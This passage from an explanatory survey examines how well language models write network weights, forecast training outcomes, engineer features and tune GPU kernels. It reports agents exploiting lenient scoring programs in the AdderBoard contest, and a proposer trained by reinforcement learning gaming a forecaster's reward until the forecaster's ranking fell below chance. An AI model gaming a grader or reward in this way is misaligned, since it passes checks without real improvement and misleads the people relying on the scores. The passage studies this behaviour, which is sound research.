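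The first feedforward layer multiplies each digit by its place value, and a second attention layer averages the results over all positions. Addition requires a sum, but softmax can only produce an average, so Litzenberger has another head compute one over the number of positions and multiplies the candidate digits by it. The comparison then gives the same result as it would with the full sum, 85.

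To write the tens digit, the network compares 8.5 tens with a mark for each digit (0.5 for 0, 1.5 for 1, and so on) and picks the digit with the nearest mark, which is 8. It then subtracts 80, leaving 5. In the ones column, 5 is halfway between the marks for 4 and 5, so the network needs a small upward adjustment to pick 5.

This design needs high numerical precision because the sum of two ten-digit numbers can have eleven digits, and every digit must be correct. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven digits, so the network needs 64-bit numbers, known as doubles. Almost nobody trains networks in doubles, and Litzenberger doubts that training could find these weights. The 33-parameter entry made with Claude Code and Gemini also relies on doubles.

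When Litzenberger had Claude Code debug the program, it mostly "corrected" things that were odd on purpose, and Litzenberger doesn't recall it fixing any of the bugs. The account doesn't list the changes, but the code contains many things that look like mistakes. For example, the attention scores that produce the place values start from −30, which makes the shares about a ten-trillionth of their usual size. Replacing −30 with a normal value would break the addition, because the network uses a variant of softmax that turns a single score x into eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Starting from 0, the first two shares would be 0.5 and 0.091, a ratio of 5.5. Starting from −30, the exponential is negligible next to the 1 in the denominator, so the ratio is 10 to about thirteen digits.

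This is one person's memory of one debugging session in early 2026, and newer models may well do better, but the failure is still informative. Common practice is usually a good guide for debugging, but here the agent needed to work out what the unusual numbers did before deciding they were wrong.

### What counts as a parameter

Litzenberger's design also shows how much the rankings depend on what counts as a parameter. *TinyAdder*, the code for the network, exists in versions with 95, 36 and 9 parameters. The count of 95 includes every nonzero weight, and the count of 36 leaves out weights that only copy a number. To reach 9, Litzenberger counted repeated values once and generated the digits 0 to 9 with a built-in function, and described this as pushing the rules.

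In *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, a Hacker News discussion, ks2048 (2026) pointed out that the network's embedding table has 14 rows and 5 columns, and that one could count all 70 numbers as parameters. Litzenberger replied that most of them are zeros, and that an equivalent table needs only 14 parameters. Both views are reasonable, because the zeros need no storage if the program specifies where they are, but deciding where to put them is part of the design.

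AdderBoard counts a shared parameter once and doesn't count fixed position encodings. According to *About the Addition Competition*, a similar but stricter contest run by the investment firm Paradigm counts frozen parameters and nearly all other numbers stored in the network. A network with a fixed table of positions could therefore have very different parameter counts in the two contests.

So the drop from 6,080 parameters to 111 required a different way of building the network, but the drop from 10 to 5 may be due more to how the parameters were counted. Ganesan reports that agents in the project exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round of attempts, and they could exploit a program that counts parameters in the same way.

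The accuracy threshold also allows designs that make some errors. Ziming Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* sketches a design that uses only three columns at a time. It gets any sum with three carries in a row wrong, but Liu estimates that it would be right 99.5% of the time, which is enough to qualify. Most of the hand-set entries on the board score 100%, so this loophole matters less than the counting.

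### Networks for other tasks

Addition is an easy case because it has a well-known procedure, which a designer only has to translate into weights. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that language models could read and write weights for much messier tasks, and called this *weight-space programming*. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), one model wrote small game-playing networks that beat networks trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It also wrote a Go-playing network with about 1.5 million parameters.

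One model edited a finished language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 131,072 of its 0.8 billion weights, or 0.016%. But if the editing model could run the network and try again, it may have found the edit by trial and error rather than by reasoning. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* raises this objection and tests models that can't execute code, run the network or query an environment.

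Writing a strategy as network weights seems harder than writing it as a program. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that models could express a game-playing strategy in code before they could express it in weights. This fits the addition example, where the procedure takes a few lines of Python and nearly all the difficulty is in making attention and ReLUs carry it out. There are known methods for this step too, and *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) lists earlier work that compiled transformers without a language model, including a 2023 paper by Lindner and colleagues.

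A designer can also cheat by calculating the weights from labelled examples, which is a form of training. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) guards against this by counting only networks whose weights don't depend on the task's data. The study had Claude models write small transformers for 17 tasks, some algorithmic and some involving language. It then took the best network by Claude Opus 5.5 for each task, described it in at most 200 words, and had it rebuilt from the description. Without a description, the models often wrote far larger networks. For the task of sorting questions by type, some were lists of hand-written rules with 207 million parameters, and these could score better than the compact original.

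*WeightBench* (2026) restricts search directly, by limiting computing time and the number of weights a model may change. Under those limits, models could still write working control networks from scratch, without trial runs. They did much worse at changing existing networks, lacking the precision to repair a fault or compress a large language model without badly damaging its other abilities. The evidence is thin, because WeightBench has only 42 tasks and allows each model one or two attempts per task, as *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) notes. Still, the pattern makes sense, because nobody chose the weights of a trained network for known purposes, as the author of a network written from scratch does.

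## Can they predict what a change will do to a trained model?

For the model with one weight, the multiplier 1 − ηa gives the effect of a new learning rate before any training. Real networks have no such formula, so researchers guess which ideas are worth a training run. Agents have the same problem, because they can propose far more changes than there is computing time to test. A reliable forecast would save most of the computing time spent on these tests, and it couldn't come from trial and error.

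### Forecasting a score from the code

Bansal and colleagues tested such forecasts on eight small tasks from past Kaggle competitions, such as spotting toxic comments, identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For each task they started with working code that scored near the middle of the public leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes to this code, then two further changes to each of the four results, for a total of twelve ideas. The same model implemented each idea and trained the result once. Three models did this for all eight tasks, producing 288 ideas, of which 269 were usable.

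In one task, the starting program classified texts by their word frequencies and had a loss of 0.432. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed training a second model and averaging the two models' predictions, which lowered the loss to 0.361.

Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, because otherwise a forecaster could do well by always predicting improvement. The harmful ideas still had to be changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith. The models often misjudged their own proposals. When they tried to improve the score, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 62% of the time and the open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded 52%.

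Five models then predicted the new score for every idea, given the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact edits to the code. Because the tasks use different metrics, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. +1σ is an improvement about as large as the typical spread of outcomes.

### R² and slope

To grade a forecaster, Bansal and colleagues plot its predicted changes against the actual ones and fit a straight line. The *slope* is how much the prediction rises when the actual change rises by one unit. *R²* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow the line. The difference is easiest to see with two invented forecasters and four ideas:

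| Idea | Actual change | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| B | −1 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| C | +1 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| D | +2 | +1.2 | +0.6 |

Both forecasters have a slope of 0.6, and both correctly predict the direction of every change. The first has an R² of 1 because each of its predictions is exactly 0.6 times the actual change, so it ranks the ideas perfectly. The second has an R² of 0.5 and ranks C above D, although D helped twice as much. R² matters more than the slope to anyone who can run only one idea.

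The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had almost the same numbers as the second forecaster:

| Model | R² | Slope | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

The ideas improved the score about 43% of the time, so always predicting a worse score would have been right at most 57% of the time. All five models beat that, and they did better still on ideas that changed the score by at least 0.25σ. The direction of smaller changes may depend on how the data happened to be split.

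Every slope is below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. For an idea that improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2σ. But a forecaster with imperfect information should stay close to the average, which by itself produces a slope below 1, so this result doesn't mean that Opus should make more extreme predictions. Regressing outcomes on predictions instead gives a slope of R² divided by the original slope, or 0.49/0.61, which is about 0.8. For every extra 1σ that Opus predicted, the outcome rose by only about 0.8σ, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too extreme.

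### What a forecast is worth when choosing ideas

Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest achieves about 70% of the best idea's gain. They assume that predictions and outcomes are jointly Gaussian with correlation r = √R², so an idea whose prediction is k standard deviations above the mean has an expected outcome r × k standard deviations above the mean.

The highest of twelve draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. For twelve ideas, this is the expected outcome of the best idea, and also how far the highest prediction is expected to be above the average prediction. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of r = √0.49 = 0.7, the idea with the highest prediction has an expected outcome 0.7 × 1.63 = 1.14 standard deviations above the mean. That is 70% of the figure for the best idea, and the percentage is the same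 for any number of ideas. For Kimi K3, it is √0.13, or 36%.

These gains are measured from the average idea, so if the average idea does harm, the top-ranked one may barely improve on the current code. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful, because most of the ideas had small effects and a few had large ones. The real benefit therefore depends on whether the model recognizes those few. Bansal and colleagues don't report what happens when an agent chooses its experiments this way.

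The benefit also varies by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, which under the same assumption correspond to 97% and 62% of the best gain. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on a tabular-data task and 0.02 on leaf classification, where its ranking was almost useless.

### Do the forecasts come from reasoning?

More reasoning improved the forecasts of the three strongest models. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. This is some evidence that the stronger models work out part of the answer rather than recall it, although a model that thinks for longer also has more chances to recall a similar experiment.

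Seeing the edits to the code helped the same three models, but most of the differences were within the noise. A written description of the idea seems to contain most of the useful information. In a separate check, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within 0.25σ of each other.

The knowledge needed to predict a change's effect can differ greatly between the published examples. In one, the task is to predict whether someone who asks for a free pizza on Reddit will get one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96σ, and the actual improvement was 2.75σ. Kimi K3 predicted a decline. A known giver almost reveals the answer, so this forecast required knowledge of the data but very little knowledge of how the model learns.

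To lower the score in the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a simple classifier's regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small. Opus predicted a decline of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ. Too strong a penalty usually hurts a classifier. In this program, though, the classifier's weights are copied into the last layer of a neural network and training continues from there, so the penalty affected only the starting point. That may be why the score didn't fall.

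Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so nobody knows the highest R² achievable on this dataset. People have also discussed these competitions online for years. A model might correctly predict that a certain feature helps with taxi fares because its training data included a winner's account.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Zhao and colleagues give the forecaster more information. Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 public training runs of language models. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code. It predicts the curve at eight later points, from 30% of the run to the end.

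Repeating the last observed value is sometimes a hard forecast to beat, so Zhao and colleagues use a *skill score* that compares each forecast with it. Suppose the last visible loss is 3.0 and the loss later falls to 2.6 and then 2.4. Repeating 3.0 gives errors of 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.5 on average. A forecast of 2.7 and 2.5 has an average error of 0.1, which is 0.2 times as large. The skill is 1 minus this ratio, or 0.8. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and a forecast worse than repeating the last value scores below 0.

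To combine runs, Zhao and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ratios. If one run has a ratio of 0.2 and a second has a ratio of 1.25, the combined ratio is √(0.2 × 1.25) = 0.5 and the skill is 0.5. With this average, halving the error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out. Zhao and colleagues also take a geometric mean across groups of runs, so a large group doesn't dominate the score.

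The strongest baseline, LC-PFN, is a small network that learned to extend curves from artificial examples. It sees only the numbers on the curve and has no information about the experiment. Zhao and colleagues also tested the language models with the curve alone:

| Forecaster | Information | Skill on loss curves | Skill on reward curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Curve, settings, description and code | 0.66 | 0.35 |
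| GPT-5.6 Sol | Curve only | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Curve, settings, description and code | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Curve only | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| LC-PFN | Curve only | 0.62 | 0.13 |

On loss curves, the lead of 0.66 over 0.62 is within the noise. The highest score in that column came from Opus 5 when it had no information about the experiment. Loss curves are usually smooth, so a forecaster can do well by extending the earlier part of the curve. The result is therefore weak evidence that any model understands training.

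Reward curves come from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each attempt at a task, and they are much noisier. Opus 5 clearly beat the curve fitter, LC-PFN, on these curves. About a third of its lead came from having the description, settings and code, and the rest came from predicting better from the same numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing from the extra information. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was as good as GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning losses, scored −0.15 on rewards because it tended to predict that they would keep rising.

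The extra information did help where the start of a curve is misleading. Many training runs begin with a *warmup*, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. A flat curve during warmup doesn't mean the model has finished learning. The full information cut Opus 5's error by 36% on pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half of the visible part of the curve, but raised it by 32% on the other pretraining runs.

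We would expect that pattern if Opus were reasoning about what warmup does, but the description may simply have helped it recognize the project, since the runs with long warmups came mostly from the same few sources. A test of two other models supports the second explanation. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a run's description, settings and code with those of a different run from the same source, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna barely changed. Those two models, at least, seem to have used the text mainly to identify the kind of run.

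### Matching settings to curves

A second task in Tea Leaves tests knowledge of settings more directly. The model sees two complete curves from the same *sweep*, a set of runs in which researchers vary a few settings, and must match each curve to its settings. Guessing gets half of the pairs right. Across 340 pairs, five of the nine models averaged between 82% and 86%, with Opus 5 at the top. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B did no better than chance.

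The models were nearly perfect on pairs of runs that differed in model size, but many of those could be answered by knowing only that larger models reach a lower loss. Pairs that differed in learning rate were much harder. A more demanding set of pairs differed in the code for the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. Every model was at chance on these when given only the listed settings. When Zhao and colleagues added the differences between the two training scripts, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% right, which is better evidence that it can connect code with its effect on a curve.

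The models' forecasts showed little of the same knowledge. Zhao and colleagues asked the models to extend the first 20% of each curve under both possible settings, then chose the pairing of settings and curves that best fitted the forecasts. GPT-5.6 Sol got 49% right and Opus 5 got 47%. On pretraining and fine-tuning runs, swapping the settings moved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast by only 14% of the gap between the two real curves. When the model wasn't shown the start of the curve, the same swap moved its forecast by 106% of the gap.

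Although the first 20% of a curve already reflects much of the settings' effect, ignoring the settings seems to have made predictions less accurate here. On the 256 pairs where predictions with and without the early curve could be compared over the same later stretch, GPT-5.6 Sol got the direction right 64% of the time without the early curve and 50% with it. The model could predict something from the settings, but it seems to have stopped using them when it had a curve to extend.

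### A change that the curve does not show

Extrapolating an early training curve doesn't help if the important change comes later. Zhao and colleagues built such a case by training 72 runs of a small language model with 124 million weights. In half of the runs, a code change froze the token embeddings from step 150. This was after the visible first 20% of training, so the early curves showed no sign of the freeze. The run that was ahead at the 20% mark also finished ahead in 46% of the 36 pairs.

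GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which also saw a description of the change, ordered all 36 pairs correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. Curve extrapolation can't explain either result.

Getting all 36 pairs right is the best evidence in the benchmark for knowledge of a mechanism, but the pairs all involve the same change, repeated with different learning rates, schedules and random starts. A model can get every pair right just by knowing that freezing part of a network early tends to hurt performance. The effect was also large compared with the variation between runs that differed only in their random start, which was typically about 0.006. Predicting the size of the increase is more impressive, although a model could have adapted that number from a published experiment on freezing.

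The same runs also differed, more subtly, in the length of the *cooldown*, the final stretch in which the learning rate falls. Opus 5 correctly ordered 73% of the 33 pairs with this difference, while choosing the current leader was correct for 45%.

A forecast can save computing time even if it doesn't come from understanding. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten pretraining sweeps and had GPT-5.6 Sol choose one run in each to continue after the 20% mark. On average, the chosen run's final loss was within 1% of the sweep's range from the best final loss. To get equally close by continuing the runs that were leading at that point, they would have had to keep a quarter of the runs in one group of sweeps and half in the other. On fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps, the forecasts were no better than keeping the leaders.

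### Runs that are about to fail

Some training runs fail because the loss jumps and doesn't recover or the reward collapses. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 such runs with 200 healthy ones and asked language models to predict the failures in advance. When the failure was 2% of the training budget away, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated a run that would fail as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. When it was 10% away, this fell to 61% for Opus 5 and 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

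A monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and false alarms stop good runs. With at most one false alarm per five healthy runs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36% of the failures and Opus 5 caught 29%. Boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method, caught 41%. A simple threshold on one logged quantity caught 51%, but the researchers had used that quantity to label 38 of the failures.

The logs may not contain enough information for anyone to predict that a run will go wrong. Forecasting is difficult because the loss can start to rise and then recover without help, as in the edge-of-stability runs described earlier. A researcher would look at the gradients, the data or the model's outputs, but the benchmark provides little or none of these. So the language models' failures show only that they can't reliably give a warning from a typical log, not that they lack the relevant knowledge.

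### Forecasts that lean on earlier experiments

The biggest improvement in predicting loss curves came from showing GPT-5.6 Sol other people's runs. When Zhao and colleagues gave it the complete curves of the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726, its error fell by 39%. Three random runs reduced it by only about 3%. Giving the models Python and files made little difference.

Similar runs also help a forecaster that has no understanding of training. FT-PFN, another curve-fitting network, received the same three similar runs and a numerical version of their settings, and reached a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When good enough examples are available, understanding training can add little to the forecast.

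The same issue affects a prediction test by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) in *TasteVal*. Their benchmark measures how well a model designs experiments for research tasks while a separate agent writes and runs the code. They asked models to predict the score of each of 1,173 of these experiments from four tasks, given the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt.

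Jaffe and Sherburn divide each prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. If scores have changed by 0.02 on average and a prediction misses by 0.01, the scaled error is 0.5. Predicting the last score again gives an average scaled error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561.

They also estimated the lowest error a forecaster could achieve, which Bansal and colleagues could not do. They repeated 24 experiments nine times each with different random starts. Even a forecaster that knew the true average result of every experiment would have an error of about 0.211, because results vary between runs. Recent models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, for an error of roughly 0.41. The real limit is probably a little higher, since the estimate leaves out differences between correct implementations of the same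 idea.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks private, so the models can't have read a winning solution, as they might have for Kaggle. But the forecasts could still rely on earlier scores. If earlier experiments in an attempt used learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03, a model can estimate the score at 0.02 by interpolating. The two baselines ignore what each experiment was about, so beating them doesn't rule out interpolation. A fairer comparison would be with a statistical model that has access to the same earlier experiments.

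### Training a model to make predictions

Researchers can train a model on logged results rather than rely on what it already knows. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights on 918 runs. It matched Opus 5 at predicting loss curves, but on reward curves it did worse than repeating the last value.

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on 497,056 programs from agents working on 17 Kaggle tasks, along with each program's output. The model predicts what a new program will print, including error messages, training logs and the final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs. Those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the much larger models that were only prompted, matched for 41.1%.

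Much of this skill is ordinary programming. More than half of the training programs crashed, and the model predicted every syntax error, which can be found just by reading the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, where it has to estimate how long training will take from the network's size, the amount of data and the number of passes over it.

The new programs also came from the same 17 tasks as the training data, so the model could learn typical scores from training. It predicted 78.1% of the final scores to within 5%. Copying a typical score for the task, without looking at the program, was that accurate for 55.2%. When Ko and colleagues tested the approach on three tasks left out of training, the match with the real output fell to 53.3%, against 42.1% for DeepSeek. So the model learned something general about programs and their results, but a large part of its lead comes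 from familiarity with the tasks.

Even so, the predictions were good enough to use. An agent that skipped running programs when the model was confident in its predictions did about as well in competitions as one that used the predictions but ran every program it chose. The first agent spent 30% to 40% less time executing programs.

### When a model learns to please the forecaster

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses the term *research world model* for a system that predicts the gain from a proposed change before anyone runs it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* uses one to train Qwen3.8-27B, through reinforcement learning, to propose better changes to the training of language models. This requires a score for about 25,600 proposals. Testing them all with real training runs, at 45 GPU-hours each, would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16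 million. Instead, the reward for each proposal is the gain predicted by GPT-6 Sol, which has 100 real results in its prompt.

At first, GPT-6 Sol could tell which of two proposals was better 72% of the time. As training continued with the same 100 results, its accuracy fell to 37%, well below chance. The proposer was learning to produce whatever proposals the forecaster rated highly, including those it overrated. Eventually the overrated proposals became so common that the higher-rated of two proposals was usually the worse one.

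One such mistake involved a change to the optimizer of NanoChat, a small open language model. GPT-6 Sol predicted that the change would improve results by 0.7 to 1.25 on a standardized scale, but it worsened them by 1.46. By step 64, the share of NanoChat proposals that were of this kind had risen from 30% to 79%.

To fix this, the researchers periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the real results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt. The share of the bad optimizer change then fell to 8%, and the forecaster's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. When they instead randomly selected which proposals to run, with the same number of real runs, the trained proposer's average gain was about a third smaller.

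With this correction, the proposer did better than GPT-6 Sol itself. The researchers also tested it after removing every result for the Qwen3 family of models from the training records and the forecaster's prompt. The proposer's changes still improved Qwen3 models by an average of 0.054 bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text. GPT-6 Sol's changes improved them by 0.022, with the other families' results in its prompt. The proposer can't have copied its changes from earlier Qwen3 experiments. But the families most similar in design to Qwen3 share most of its components, so a change that helps one of them may well help Qwen3 too. The proposer could suggest such a change without working out why it helps.

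The drop from 72% to 37% also limits what we can conclude from the other accuracy figures. The estimate that Opus 5.5 captures 70% of the best idea's gain applies to ideas that nobody had selected because Opus predicted they would do well. An agent that learns from such forecasts, or searches thousands of ideas for the one with the highest prediction, will tend to find ideas that the forecaster gets wrong.

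## Can they fit code to a particular model or chip?

A change that helps one model may not help another. Suppose a feature x takes the values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the numbers to predict are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A linear model multiplies x by a weight and adds a constant, and the best-fitting line predicts 0.89, 0.91, 1.11 and 3.09. If a programmer replaces x with its base-10 logarithm, a linear model predicts all four numbers exactly.

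A decision tree gains almost nothing from the logarithm, because it only compares x with a threshold. Taking logarithms keeps positive numbers in the same order, so the tree can still split these four rows in the same three ways. But the logarithm may change how the tree splits new rows. Suppose the tree puts its threshold halfway between 10 and 100. Without the logarithm, the threshold is 55. With it, the threshold is 1.5, which corresponds to an x of about 32, so a new row with x = 40 would fall on the other side of the split.

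Anyone who knows how both models work can predict this before training either. Fitting code to a chip is the same kind of problem, because the fastest way to do a calculation depends on the chip's memory and the sizes of the arrays.

### Features for a named model

*Feature engineering* is the design of new input columns, such as log x. Two early systems use a language model for this. CAAFE (2023) gives it a description of the dataset, and OCTree (2024) has it propose one rule at a time. Both use the score on validation data, rows held back from training, to decide what to keep. Neither tells the language model what kind of model will use the features.

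*MedFeat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies that information. The system trains a model, measures how much each column contributes to its predictions, and shows a language model a few of the columns. The prompt also lists kinds of features to propose and to avoid. For logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, it recommends combinations of columns. For XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, it advises against simple thresholds and rescaling, which trees don't need. The system then retrains the model with each proposed feature and keeps the best proposal unless the validation score falls by more than a small tolerance.

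Across seven medical tasks, such as predicting death in intensive care, removing the information about the learner lowered the average AUROC by 1.9%, or about 1.4 percentage points. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Scores varied by about 1.2 points between random splits of the data, so the benefit of including this information is small.

The accepted features are better evidence that the prompt had an effect. Features that measure the range of a patient's readings made up 19.2% of those accepted for logistic regression and 6.1% for XGBoost, while trends over time appeared only for XGBoost. Validation favors features that suit each learner, but it probably didn't cause this difference by itself. The older systems also select by validation score, and their mix of features hardly changed between the two learners.

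It is less clear whether the prompt's advice was good. For logistic regression, it discourages "monotonic remappings that leave the linear decision boundary unchanged". The logarithm is a monotonic remapping, and it was the right transformation for the linear model at the start of this section. With two features, it can turn a straight boundary into a curved one. The warning strictly covers only remappings that have no effect, but a language model could easily read it as advice against logarithms. In an illustrative log for XGBoost, the language model multiplied a patient's age by a deprivation score, although the prompt had told it to avoid trivial interactions. The system kept the feature because the validation score rose.

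The average AUROC stayed between 71.5% and 72.4% whether the language model was GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or the much smaller Qwen-3.6-27B. We would expect a wider gap if success depended mainly on a deep understanding of the learner.

Features often help learners they weren't designed for. *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026) tested one set of generated features with four learners. The features raised AUROC by 0.053 for XGBoost, 0.048 for logistic regression and 0.018 for a small neural network. *LLM-FE* (2025) also found gains for XGBoost, a neural network and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on many tables. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that its features transfer reliably between learners. This makes sense for a feature that extracts a fact from a document, since it gives every learner new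 information. A logarithm only rearranges existing information, so its value depends much more on the learner.

For some learners, the best choice is to leave the data alone. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 standard treatments, including logarithms, on 13 small datasets. Even with the best treatment for each dataset chosen in hindsight, the median gain on classification tasks fell from 1.21 points for the first version of TabPFN to 0.25 for the third. The typical treatment didn't help any version. No language model designed these treatments, but the result implies that a designer that knows its learner should sometimes propose nothing. A system that prompts for a new feature in every round makes that answer unlikely.

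### Why a kernel is fast or slow

A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics chip (GPU) or other accelerator. These chips calculate much faster than they fetch data from their main memory. They also have a small amount of fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and much of the skill in writing a kernel is in using this fast memory well.

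*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) gives an example where speed is limited by how fast the chip moves data to and from memory, so faster arithmetic would not help. To update a model with 14.7 billion weights, the chip reads each weight and its gradient, then writes the new weight. At two bytes per number, that is 88 gigabytes. The chip moves about 1.5 terabytes per second, so the update should take 59 milliseconds. The measured time was 56.

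One way to reduce the traffic is *fusion*. Suppose a program adds a constant to every number in an array and then sets the negative results to zero. If each step is a separate kernel, the program reads and writes the whole array twice. A fused kernel does both steps while the numbers are in fast memory, which halves the traffic.

*Tiling* helps when a calculation uses the same numbers repeatedly. Each entry in the product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices needs a row of one and a column of the other. Fetching them again for every entry would take about 2.1 billion reads. If the kernel instead computes a 64 × 64 tile of the product at a time, it uses each number it fetches for 64 entries, and the total falls to about 34 million. Larger tiles reduce traffic further, but they must fit in the fast memory and can waste work at the edges. A 130 × 130 product needs four 128 × 128 tiles, which together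 hold almost four times as many entries as the product. The best tile size therefore depends on both the chip and the shape of the matrices.

FlashAttention, the most common way to compute attention in transformers, combines these ideas. Code that calculates the attention scores, the softmax and the weighted average in separate steps writes every score to main memory and reads it back. With 8,192 tokens, that is about 67 million scores for every head. Fusing the steps would avoid these transfers, but a numerically safe softmax first subtracts the largest score, which the program can't find until it has computed them all.

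The solution is a running maximum. The kernel reads the keys and values in blocks, and for each query it keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials (o). When a block contains a new maximum m′, the old sums are too large, because the kernel subtracted too little from the earlier scores. For any earlier score s,

e^(s − m′) = e^(s − m) × e^(m − m′)

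so multiplying both old sums by e^(m − m′) corrects every earlier term at once. Take four keys with scores 1, 2, 4 and 3 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40, in blocks of two:

| Step | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the first block (scores 1 and 2) | 2 | 1.368 | 23.68 |
| Find the new maximum and multiply by e⁻² | 4 | 0.185 | 3.20 |
| Add the second block (scores 4 and 3) | 4 | 1.553 | 47.92 |

The output is 47.92 / 1.553 = 30.86, the same as an ordinary softmax over all four scores gives. The kernel does slightly more arithmetic but never stores the full table of scores. A programmer inventing this method would have to know that memory traffic is the bottleneck and notice that the exponentials allow a late correction. Writing it today is much easier because FlashAttention is so widely used that a language model can recall it.

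### AlphaEvolve

Tuning a kernel suits a search loop well, because a program can time each version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that Google DeepMind built for such problems:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks one program from its database to improve, and several others as inspiration.
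3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material from the engineer.
4. A language model replies with edits. In the 2025 system, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the result. It can run easy tests first, so that bad programs drop out early.
6. It adds the new program and its score to the database, then returns to step 2.

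One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to choose tiles for a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. Previously, Google's engineers could either search for good tiles again whenever the input shapes changed or spend months writing a rule that covered every shape. Such a rule has to account for the chip's memory, the tile shapes that suit the chip, the operations fused into the kernel, and details of the compiler. AlphaEvolve wrote one and timed each version on TPUs, Google's own chips.

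Novikov and colleagues collected the shapes that engineers used, gave half to the search and kept half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The rule only chooses tile sizes, so it doesn't change the mathematical operation. Results on the held-out shapes show that the rule generalizes beyond the shapes used in the search, although both sets came from the same users and the same kernel.

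We can't tell from this result how much the models knew about TPUs, because every prompt could include the timings of earlier attempts. Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately on two mathematical problems. The results got worse when they removed the background material and when they started from the same program every time, so knowledge and feedback both mattered there. Nobody has reported the same test for the kernel.

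AlphaEvolve also edited the low-level code that a compiler had produced for FlashAttention. Novikov and colleagues report a 32% speed-up for one configuration on GPUs, which Google DeepMind (2025) gives as "up to a 32.5% speedup". FlashAttention already had its running maximum, so AlphaEvolve was refining an efficient method for one case. At this level, the gains come from choosing when to move data and in what order to run operations. AlphaEvolve checked each edit on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

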